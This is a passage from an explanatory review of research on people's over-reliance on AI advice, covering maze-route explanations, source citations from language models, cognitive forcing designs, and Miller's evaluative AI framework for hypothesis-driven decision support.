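A clinician shown a heat map still has to make the diagnosis to check the AI's answer, but other explanations let people spot a mistake almost at once. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments on such explanations, in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI. On the largest mazes, people who saw the AI's route accepted fewer of its wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

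### When checking is worth the effort

Researchers often put over-reliance down to biases such as anchoring. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that it is partly a choice, though people may not make it consciously. Someone who has an AI's answer can do the task alone, check the answer or simply accept it. People will tend to check only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the time and effort involved. An explanation can therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much quicker or easier.

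Many of the explanations in earlier experiments did not make the AI's advice easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading the arguments in Bansal and colleagues' study took about as much effort as answering the questions unaided. In another experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its total by listing the calories in each ingredient. Those numbers were about as hard to judge as the total.

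A simplified rule, which is not from the paper, shows how the parts of this account fit together. Checking pays when

(1 − *p*) × *q* × *V* > cost of checking

where *p* is the AI's accuracy, *q* the chance that a check catches an error and *V* the value of a right answer. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors and a right answer is worth 50 pence. A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 pence. Someone who would have to spend more than 4 pence worth of effort does better to accept the answer unchecked.

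Each check is worth less when the AI is more accurate. In this example, a check is worth 2 pence at 95% accuracy and only 0.4 pence at 99%. People who respond to these incentives will catch a smaller share of a better system's mistakes, although it will make fewer of them. Medicine has a further problem, because the doctor spends time on the check but the patient suffers most from a missed error.

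The rule also assumes people never reject a right answer after checking it. If they wrongly reject 5% of right answers, they lose 0.9 × 0.05 × 50 = 2.25 pence per check, more than half of what they gain. If they wrongly reject more than about 9%, checking does more harm than good even when it takes no effort. A useful explanation has to make errors easy to spot without making people doubt many right answers.

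### Three sizes of maze

Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. The small mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the large ones 50 by 50. The simulated AI suggested the right exit for exactly 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people got right on their own in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

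Participants practised with feedback, first alone and then with the AI. In the main part, which gave no feedback, people with small or medium mazes got 30 suggestions, six of them wrong, and people with large mazes got 15, three of them wrong.

The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how much more often people accepted wrong answers in one condition than in another. The numbers appear to be differences in log-odds, and they are not percentage points. If they are log-odds, 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high.

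| Mazes | More over-reliance expected with | Compared with | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and small | Answer only, medium maze | Answer only, small maze | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Small | Answer only | Drawn route | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | Answer only | Drawn route | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Large | Answer only | Drawn route | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium | Written route | Drawn route | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
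| Large | Written route | Drawn route | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Large | Bonus of 1 cent | Bonus of 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

On small mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference, as the researchers had predicted, because people could easily solve the maze themselves. The researchers had expected a benefit on medium mazes but found no clear one. On large mazes, the route reduced over-reliance. An exploratory analysis found that it also made people more accurate overall, so they had not just become more suspicious of every suggestion.

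The written route was a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up", which participants had to trace on the maze themselves. It described the same kind of path as the drawing, but people who got it accepted about as many wrong answers as people who got no explanation. This result fits the cost-benefit account well, although the researchers recruited the written-route group later and compared it with people from the first experiment, so they did not assign people to the two groups at random.

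To see how far over-reliance could fall, the researchers also tested a route that turned blue after it passed through a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer. But they received only 45 wrong suggestions in total, so a true acceptance rate of about 6% could still have produced this result by chance. The blue line is also unrealistic, because a system that can detect its own illegal move could withdraw the answer instead.

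The experiment with bonuses is the best evidence that over-reliance is partly a choice. In it, 114 people earned 1 cent for each right answer on half of the mazes and 50 cents on the other half. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers on the 50-cent mazes, though these were no easier to check. Under the simplified rule, if the AI is right 80% of the time and a check catches 80% of its errors, a check was worth 8 cents at the high bonus and 0.16 cents at the low one. At the study's basic pay of 20 cents a minute, 8 cents would pay for 24 seconds of work and 0.16 cents for about half a second.

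The last experiment measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They repeatedly chose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and fewer credits for a maze with an explanation, and the lower offer changed after each choice. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more (just under 2 cents) for a drawn route than for a written one. People evidently valued explanations that saved them work, but some may have wanted an easier maze more than a better way to check the AI's answer.

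Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier begun two studies in which participants answered questions about Wikipedia articles and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. They stopped both early because the effects looked small. Many participants who saw no highlights said they had skimmed or searched the text, so apparently even five paragraphs were easy enough to search that highlights saved little effort. That interpretation is plausible, but the researchers reached it after seeing the disappointing results, and then chose a task in which an explanation could save far more work. The maze results therefore show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but not that they usually will.

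### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld make a broader claim in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation helps people and an AI outperform either alone only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. It need not describe how the model arrived at that answer. They sorted 29 earlier results accordingly:

| | Complementary performance | Unclear | No complementary performance |
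|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation does not allow it | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear cases, which include the reviews and logical-reasoning questions that Bansal and colleagues used, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, with or without explanations.

The pattern is less conclusive than it looks. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were known. In several of the 21 failures, the AI was much more accurate than the people, who would have found it hard to beat with any explanation. The list also includes Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study as a failure, even though nobody knew which treatments were best, and the maze study as a success, although the drawn route clearly helped only on the largest mazes.

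A person can check a route drawn through a maze by following it, whereas solving the maze can mean exploring many dead ends. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, which have no known fast method of solution but have solutions that can be checked quickly. An open route proves that an exit is reachable, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the exit is unreachable, because there may be another way through.

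Whether a route helps also depends on the question. Suppose someone wants to know which of three exits is closest. Fok and Weld predict that showing a route to one exit will not help, because it gives no information about the other two. They predict that showing the shortest route to each exit will help. They did not test this, and the person would still have to trust that each route was the shortest.

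A feature attribution rarely allows a comparable check. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlighted words are positive, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A person has to read the whole review to discover this, and by then has done the task without help. Occasionally an attribution reveals an obvious flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Even then, the diagnosis could be right for the wrong reason, so the doctor still has to diagnose the patient from scratch.

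A cited passage can be as easy to check as a maze route. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives his birthplace, a reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. This works only if the source is reliable and the passage answers the question. For example, a passage about a medical treatment may be accurate without showing whether the treatment suits a particular patient.

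Fok and Weld also question whether people should always be blamed for following a wrong answer. If someone who is right 60% of the time follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, the usual definition still counts this as over-reliance whenever the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by what the person could have expected beforehand, which they call strategy-graded reliance. By this standard, it is also sensible to skip a check that takes more effort than it is worth, whatever the outcome.

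### What an ideal reasoner would gain

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to work out the most an explanation could add. They imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each combination of inputs goes with each outcome and always makes the decision with the highest expected value. In a medical case, the inputs might be the patient's scan and test results, and the decision might be whether to perform a biopsy.

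Let *x* be the inputs, *ŷ* the model's answer and *z* the explanation. Methods such as LIME and SHAP produce *z* from the inputs and the model's output. An ideal reasoner who already has these could in principle work out the explanation too, so seeing it changes nothing:

R(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = R(*x*, *ŷ*)

Here R is the best average result anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. If *x* includes everything the model used, the model's answer adds no information either, and both sides equal R(*x*). An explanation of this kind can't add to the information in the case, and may lose some of it.

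The maze's walls, which are visible on the screen, already determine which exit is right, so a drawn route adds no information about the exit. The route helps only because people are slow at tracing corridors. An ideal reasoner would have no such difficulty, so any benefit from an explanation must come from helping people with reasoning they find difficult.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe several such limits. Some people take in only part of what the data show, and an explanation may make the rest easier to use. Others understand the case but lack time to work out the best decision. They may compare the AI's reasons with their own knowledge to judge whether its answer is good enough to accept. But someone who knows nothing about the subject cannot tell sensible reasons from bad ones, and needs a direct statement such as the probability that the answer is right. In *Why does explainable AI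 miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often do not count such probabilities as explainable AI.

Explanations could still help doctors despite the proof, because no doctor has the ideal reasoner's knowledge. The proof can help researchers choose what to test. Before an experiment, they can estimate how much better the ideal reasoner would do if it used the details of each case than if it made the same decision every time. They can then ask how much of that information people's decisions already reflect. If people's decisions already reflect most of it, using the inputs better cannot improve those decisions much.

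Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied this method to two earlier studies. For the beer and book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, most explanations contained almost no useful information beyond people's own judgements, and they changed accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points. For the fake hotel reviews, there was much more room for improvement, and heat maps raised accuracy by 10 points. But random highlights raised it by 7 points, which again suggests that much of the gain came from people deferring to the AI.

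The three researchers also reject Fok and Weld's view that explanations must be verifiable to help. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy, for instance, doesn't let people verify any single answer, but it can help them decide when to rely on knowledge the AI lacks. Explanations could work the same way. If a sepsis tool lists its inputs, a clinician can see that it had no ultrasound result and give more weight to their own scan. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show how often unverifiable explanations help, and the experiments Fok and Weld list give little reason for optimism.

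### Language models that cite sources

Language models offer more opportunities for easy checks, because they can link to a page that contains the fact in question. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links reduced agreement with wrong answers. When the model was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% if they did not. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they were. Across all questions with links, those who opened one took about a minute longer. Participants earned the same flat fee whether they were right or wrong, and 189 of the 308 never opened a link.

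Some written explanations contained contradictions that readers could use to spot the mistake, much as they could with the maze routes. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is only about half. Participants still agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it did not. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so the questions may have differed in other ways.

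Citations can also increase trust even when nobody reads them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random, but participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

Taking people straight to the evidence can make checking easier. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that marks the evidence for an AI's answer on the web page itself. In a study with 92 users, the marks raised accuracy from 65% to 77% and cut the average checking time from 73 to 67 seconds. Users confirmed right answers in 71 seconds instead of 82. They spent about as long as before on wrong answers but caught more of them, so the marks improved their judgement and didn't just make them more willing to agree.

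Explanations that speed up checking do not always improve it. *HoT* (2025) reports a test in which people judged a language model's solutions to arithmetic and reading problems. Highlights linked the model's reasoning to the facts it used from the question. They cut the average time from about 62 to 47 seconds and helped people recognise right answers, but they also made people more likely to believe wrong ones. A highlight can show that a number appears in the question, but the model may still have used it in the wrong calculation.

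More detailed evidence can also be too much work to use. *PaperTrail* (2026) splits a language model's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches them with evidence from the papers. In a test with 26 researchers, this lowered their trust in the answers compared with ordinary citations, but they edited the model's text much as they did with ordinary citations. They liked the idea of checking each claim, but did little of it because of time pressure, slow responses and a complicated interface.

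## Making people think before they see the AI's advice

Links and drawn routes can reduce over-reliance by making advice easier to check. Cognitive forcing instead adds a step to the interface that makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. Medicine and aviation already use similar steps, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead decide how far to follow the AI from a general impression of its competence.

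### Three ways to hold back advice about a meal

In the experiment, 199 people from Mechanical Turk tried to cut the carbohydrates in photographed meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then picked a replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. Someone guessing would get both right about 1% of the time. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that contained little carbohydrate.

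Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion at once, along with an explanation that listed how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. One of them also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs held the same suggestion and explanation back:

- Answer first: people made both choices alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
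- Wait: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.
- On request: people saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
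| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI in removing the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance on the AI when people chose which ingredient to remove. But when the AI was wrong, people without it still found the right ingredient almost twice as often as people using the forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, although each had too few participants to rule out a moderate difference.

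### Why less over-reliance did not raise accuracy

Forcing more than tripled the share of right ingredients on the meals the AI got wrong, yet accuracy across all meals barely moved. The AI was wrong about only three of every 12 meals, so

accuracy = 0.75 × (accuracy when the AI is right) + 0.25 × (accuracy when it is wrong)

The published averages therefore imply that, when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient from about 72% of meals in the ordinary designs and about 67% in the forcing designs. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals the AI got wrong and lowered it by about five points on the rest. Weighted by their share of the meals, the gain was just under five points and the loss just under four, so overall accuracy rose by one point.

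When the AI's advice appears only on request, people who never ask for it avoid following wrong advice but also miss the benefit of right advice. People who answer before seeing the advice may also keep a wrong answer when the AI offers the right one.

With the same gains and losses, forcing would have no net effect on accuracy if the AI were right about 79% of the time. At 90%, it would lower accuracy by two to three percentage points. These figures are rough, since people would probably respond differently to a better AI, but they show that forcing becomes less useful as the AI improves. It could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did much more damage than ignoring right advice.

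### Who likes forcing, and who benefits

Thinking before seeing the AI's advice takes effort, which people tend to avoid. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Louise David and colleagues at Radboud University analysed more than 100 studies and found this tendency across a large range of tasks.

In the meal experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale), but did not find the task more difficult. They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues still concluded that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Their main evidence is that people did better on the AI's mistakes when they trusted and liked the tool less. But someone who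 distrusts AI for unrelated reasons will also reject more of its mistakes, whichever design they use.

The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thought, and split participants into a higher and a lower half. They concluded that forcing mostly benefited the higher half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of entirely right answers from 2% to 11% in the higher half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half, where the change was not significant. But the share of answers that named the right ingredient to remove rose by 21 points in the higher half and 17 points in the lower half, and both gains were significant. The evidence that forcing widens the gap between the halves is therefore weak.

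People who enjoyed thinking were no more resistant to bad advice in the ordinary designs. They followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the other half of participants, who more often made a different mistake of their own. Those who enjoyed thinking were also the ones who trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

### Radiologists who answered first

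*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the answer-first design on experts doing their usual work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI gave its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and the other eight saw it only after completing a first diagnosis.

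The radiologists who answered first hardly used the advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, and when they had disagreed with the AI, they switched 5% of the time. They confirmed 65% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 71% for radiologists who saw the flags from the start. This difference came almost entirely from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

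Overall accuracy was 90% for those who answered first, 91% for the others and 94% for the AI. High accuracy was easy to reach because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who marked every finding as absent would have scored 93%. The two groups missed 17% and 16% of real findings and the AI missed 18%, so the AI was more accurate only because it raised fewer false alarms.

On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who answered before seeing the AI's advice were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%). The meal experiment showed the same pattern, but with so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance. The order also made little difference to final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' skin-diagnosis experiments.

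Answering first did not take longer: both groups averaged just over three minutes per X-ray, perhaps because radiologists who saw the AI's advice at once considered it more carefully. Those radiologists also said the AI had helped them with 36% of the images, compared with 17% for those who answered first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis is an unwelcome interruption. They propose showing the advice at once and asking for a written reason only when a radiologist disagrees with a confident AI on a critical finding. That would catch some careless rejections, but it would also make wrong advice easier to accept than to reject.

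### Learning from an explanation without an answer

People who think about advice should also learn from it, so Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured learning to test how deeply people process explanations. Participants decided which of two meals contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. They answered three questions on each of eight facts, such as avocados being a significant source of fat: one to measure what they already knew, one with help, and one to test what they had learned.

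The researchers scored learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved. Someone who rises from 50% to 75% right has made half of the possible improvement and scores 0.5. Each row of the table comes from a separate experiment with 221 to 268 people. The last two columns show how much the same people learned without AI, when they only found out afterwards whether they were right, with or without an explanation.

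| What the AI provided | Improvement while using it | Learning | Learning from right-or-wrong feedback | Learning from feedback with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| The same, after people had answered | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three designs improved people's decisions at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than simple feedback did. With that design, people were told that avocados are a significant source of fat and had to work out for themselves which meal to choose. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants led to the same conclusions. Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from navigation aids, where people who saw their position on a map without turn arrows found their way as well as people who had the arrows,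 and learned more about the route.

The answer-first result is a problem for the usual view that cognitive forcing works by making people engage with the AI's explanation. Participants who answered first often switched to the AI's answer, yet learned nothing measurable from its explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may reduce over-reliance by making people consult their own knowledge more carefully, without getting them to combine it with what the AI tells them.

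The AI in these experiments was always right, although participants were told it might be wrong. This strengthens the negative results, because people saw only true facts and still failed to learn them. But it is a serious limitation for the explanation-only design, because the experiment could not measure over-reliance. Withholding the recommendation does not protect people from a false explanation. A person told that some lean food is high in fat would probably choose the wrong meal, and might remember the false fact better because they had thought about it. The researchers also never randomly assigned people to get an explanation with or without a recommendation, so the two designs can only be compared across separate experiments. Later tests of evaluative AI have used the explanation-only design as a comparison group.

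### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

People can learn from an explanation that comes with a recommendation if it addresses what they were likely to think. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was 62 and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her, but that the AI suggested pilates. They also read that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

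This is a contrastive explanation, which gives reasons for choosing one option over another. To write it, the tool has to predict the answer the person would have given. The researchers trained one model on an exercise expert's choices and another on choices that laypeople had made without help. Both score how well an exercise suits a character's fitness, goals and preferences, but give these different weights. For each feature, the tool then calculates

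difference = expert's weight × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the likely human choice)

Features with a positive difference favour the AI's choice, and those with a negative difference favour the human choice. Leaving out features on which the two choices are equal keeps the explanation short. A language model turns the remaining features into a paragraph.

Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with their version of the tool, and five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. The table gives the scores on the last five questions, adjusted for how well people did on the first five.

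| Version | Score without help afterwards | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with the likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Own answer first, then contrast with it | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the contrast with the likely human choice learned significantly more than people who saw only reasons for the AI's choice (p = 0.02), but the extra eight points amount to less than half a question out of five. The advantage over a random contrast was less certain (p = 0.09), so the benefit may come partly from comparing any two options. Comparisons with the group that had no AI are less reliable, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% with the AI's help but not people who scored that low alone.

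The contrast did not improve decisions made with the tool. Decisions were 56% to 58% accurate with the two contrasts aimed at a human answer and with the one-sided reasons. When the AI was wrong, people using any version of the tool were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. But whenever the AI was wrong, the "likely human choice" on the screen was wrong too, so the experiment does not show whether a correct alternative would help people reject bad advice.

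Answering first reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment, but not here. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an argument aimed at a person's own answer was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of thinking first. People who answered first also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the contrast before answering. This is stronger evidence that people dislike answering first than the meal experiment's ratings, because it comes from a direct comparison of randomly assigned groups.

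Neither study shows that the learning lasts. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing and similar prompts within single sessions, so their long-term effects on professional skill remain unknown.

### Partial explanations and questions about a plan

Some newer designs show the AI's answer immediately but make people work before they accept it. One leaves out part of the explanation so that people have to reconstruct it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions.

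Answering first is often impractical with language models, because someone who has already written a report no longer needs the AI's draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead asked people about the AI's plan, the list of steps it proposes to follow. They gave 214 people writing tasks with AI help. Before deciding whether the AI's draft was ready to use, one group identified unstated assumptions in the plan, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

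Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both kinds of question seemed no better and possibly worse, so more forcing is not always more effective. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, even though the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance more, which suggests a company choosing between such designs should not rely on users' ratings.

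### Does forcing only delay the recommendation?

Tim Miller accepts that forcing improves on ordinary explanations but thinks it doesn't fix their main fault. He imagines an adviser called Bluster, who always tells people which decision is right, even when unsure, and then argues for it. A forcing tool does the same after a pause. A doctor who suspects a cold during the pause gets no help testing that idea if the tool then gives advice about flu.

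A pause can change what people do, as it did in the meal experiment. But the results from the radiology study support Miller, because most of the radiologists had finished thinking by the time the advice arrived and saw little reason to start again.

Miller counts the explanation-only design as recommendation-driven too, even though it never shows the recommendation, because the explanation concerns only the machine's answer. This fairly describes the food questions, where people got a fact about avocados that pointed to one of the two meals and no evidence for the other. The contrastive explanations come closer to what Miller wants because they mention advantages of the person's likely choice. But they always conclude that the AI's choice is better, so they cannot help when the person is right and the AI is wrong.

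### Intuition and deliberate thought

The case for forcing people to think first draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Some researchers conclude that tools should encourage slow thinking and keep fast thinking from interfering. Miller warns against this because a tool that overrides intuition may waste experts' experience. Studies of experts at work suggest that they use intuition to find a few likely options and then test them. He also cites a study by Coderre and colleagues in which intuition led to better diagnoses in gastroenterology than step-by-step testing of hypotheses. However, doctors may rely on intuition more for cases they find easy, which could explain some of that difference.

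Miller also cites Schulze and Hertwig's argument that many experiments exaggerate the failings of intuition. These experiments give people a written scenario and ask for a single judgement, but many biases shrink when people can practise and get feedback. Finally, he objects that the experiments showing poor engagement with explanations used ordinary people with little at stake. The reliance literature has the same weakness, as 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

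Buçinca and colleagues agree with much of this. They write that pattern-matching from long experience is an important part of expertise, and that good decisions need both kinds of thinking. They also want to interrupt a different shortcut from the expert's. A radiologist who recognises a fracture at a glance relies on knowledge of X-rays, while someone who accepts an answer because the AI is usually right relies on a rule of thumb about the AI. Forcing can block the second habit without affecting the first. Asking people for an answer before the advice appears even lets them start from their intuition, which a 30-second wait or a set of questions about assumptions does not.

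Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice has a drawback when they then ignore the advice. The radiologists who answered first had a median of nine years' experience, and they rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed.

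## The evaluative AI proposal and how its evidence is computed

The radiologists who had already diagnosed their X-rays gained little from advice about someone else's answer. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed a framework called evaluative AI, in which a tool should respond to the answer a person already has in mby giving evidence for and against it. In this form of hypothesis-driven support, the person chooses which options to examine, and the tool supplies evidence about them without having to recommend one. Miller's paper argues for the design but does not test it.

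### Bluster and Prudence

Miller's argument starts with two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who have both shown excellent judgement in the past. Bluster argues for a single answer. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and tells you what counts for and against it. If you mention another option, Prudence does the same for that one, and carries on until you decide, without ever giving you an answer.

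Miller finds two faults in Bluster's approach. People struggle to judge how far to trust a recommendation, so they either fixate on it or dismiss it. They also lose control, because Bluster decides which option they hear about.

When Miller asked the audience at one of his talks which friend they would prefer, only three out of more than 100 people chose Bluster. This shows that people like the description of Prudence, not that they would decide better with Prudence's help. Bluster is also described as giving an answer even when unsure. A fairer comparison would use a friend who admits doubt, just as the AI in Bansal and colleagues' experiments showed confidence scores.

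The preference may also not hold when people use a real tool. Prudence makes people do more work, and Miller expects that participants in experiments will choose to do less work and get worse results.

### How people reason towards a diagnosis

The other half of the argument is that recommendations do not fit the way people make decisions. Miller draws on abductive reasoning, which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described in the nineteenth century. It means forming hypotheses that could explain an observation and judging how likely each one is. Miller sets it out in five steps, which a doctor might go through as follows:

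1. The doctor notices something that needs explaining, such as a sore on a patient's back that keeps bleeding.
2. They think of possible causes.
3. They look for evidence that supports or undermines each cause, which may suggest new ones.
4. They settle on the cause that fits best, perhaps provisionally.
5. They reopen the question if new evidence turns up.

A recommendation offers an answer to step four but little help with steps two and three. If the AI also gives an explanation, the doctor has to work out the AI's reasoning as well as the cause of the patient's symptoms, and understanding that reasoning may not bring them any closer to a diagnosis. The chart of measurements in Sivaraman and colleagues' study left sepsis clinicians in this position. Evaluative AI is supposed to keep the doctor focused on which disease explains the symptoms.

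Miller built the framework around a more recent account of the same process, the data/frame theory that the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues published in 2007. A frame is a person's current idea of what is going on, for instance that the sore is a cancer, and the data are what they observe. People use the frame to decide what to look for next, and may adjust or abandon it because of what they find. According to Miller's summary of the research, good decision-makers look for evidence against each option as well as for it. In *FOCUS*, a technical report from the company Klein Associates, Sieck, Klein and colleagues, who developed the theory, concluded that their data appeared to support it.

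The most relevant evidence Miller cites is a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then tested it by looking for evidence against it. This is a good reason to give people evidence against the idea they favour, but a weaker reason to give them a balanced view of many options, since open-mindedness alone helped little. The trainees who tested their ideas may also have been better anaesthetists to begin with, in which case giving the others the same evidence might not have helped them as much.

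Describing how experts think also doesn't establish that a tool should follow their thinking. A doctor who asks only about carcinoma will get evidence only about carcinoma, even if the patient has something else. It is also not obvious when the tool should offer its evidence. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to keep an evaluative tool's support in step with human reasoning. It proposes letting people correct the evidence and add hypotheses. The AI would then rescore each hypothesis.

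### Six criteria for good support

Miller compares evaluative AI with older designs on six criteria. He based five on Yates and Potworowski's list of ten decision issues and added the sixth himself. The table gives his scores for three of the designs.

| Criterion | The tool should help people | Recommendation with explanation | Cognitive forcing | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | find options and narrow them down | no | partly | yes |
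| Possibilities | see what could happen under each option | partly | partly | yes |
| Judgement | judge which outcomes are most likely | partly | partly | yes |
| Value | see how each option would affect the people involved | no | no | no |
| Trade-offs | weigh the options against each other | partly | partly | yes |
| Understandable | see how the tool works and when it fails | yes | yes | yes |

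Miller chose the criteria and assigned the marks, so the table summarises his argument and isn't independent evidence for it. Evaluative AI is designed to help people explore and compare options, so it naturally does well on criteria that require this. The criteria omit speed and effort, on which a plain recommendation would do best.

The last row is also too favourable. A doctor who sees evidence for and against carcinoma learns something about that diagnosis, but not necessarily how the tool calculated the evidence or for which patients the tool tends to be wrong.

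The row for value shows what all these designs leave out. A doctor might reasonably order a biopsy even when melanoma is not the most likely diagnosis, because missing a melanoma would be so harmful. None of the tools Miller considers would help the doctor weigh that harm.

### A screen for diagnosing skin lesions

Miller's paper includes a simple prototype for diagnosing skin lesions. It lists seven possible diagnoses and puts three likely ones in bold: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). The doctor picks one to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's location on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change as evidence against. The doctor can explore other diagnoses in the same way, and makes the final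 choice without learning which one the tool would have picked.

Unlike QMR, which waited for the doctor to enter a suspected diagnosis, this tool starts by shortening the list, which is itself a judgement. If the patient has one of the four diagnoses that are not in bold, the doctor may never consider it. Miller suggests highlighting every option that is close enough in probability to the leading one, perhaps without displaying the probabilities, because he worries that people would fixate on the option with the highest number as they do on a recommendation.

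He also sketches other arrangements. In one, the doctor names a finding that supports a diagnosis, and the tool shows the findings that most strongly contradict that diagnosis. In another, the tool shows nothing until the doctor has chosen, and then responds only if its own assessment differs strongly enough. This resembles the critiquing programs of the 1980s. It also loses part of what distinguishes Prudence, because the tool then shows the doctor which answers it rates most likely.

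### When to use it, and whether people will

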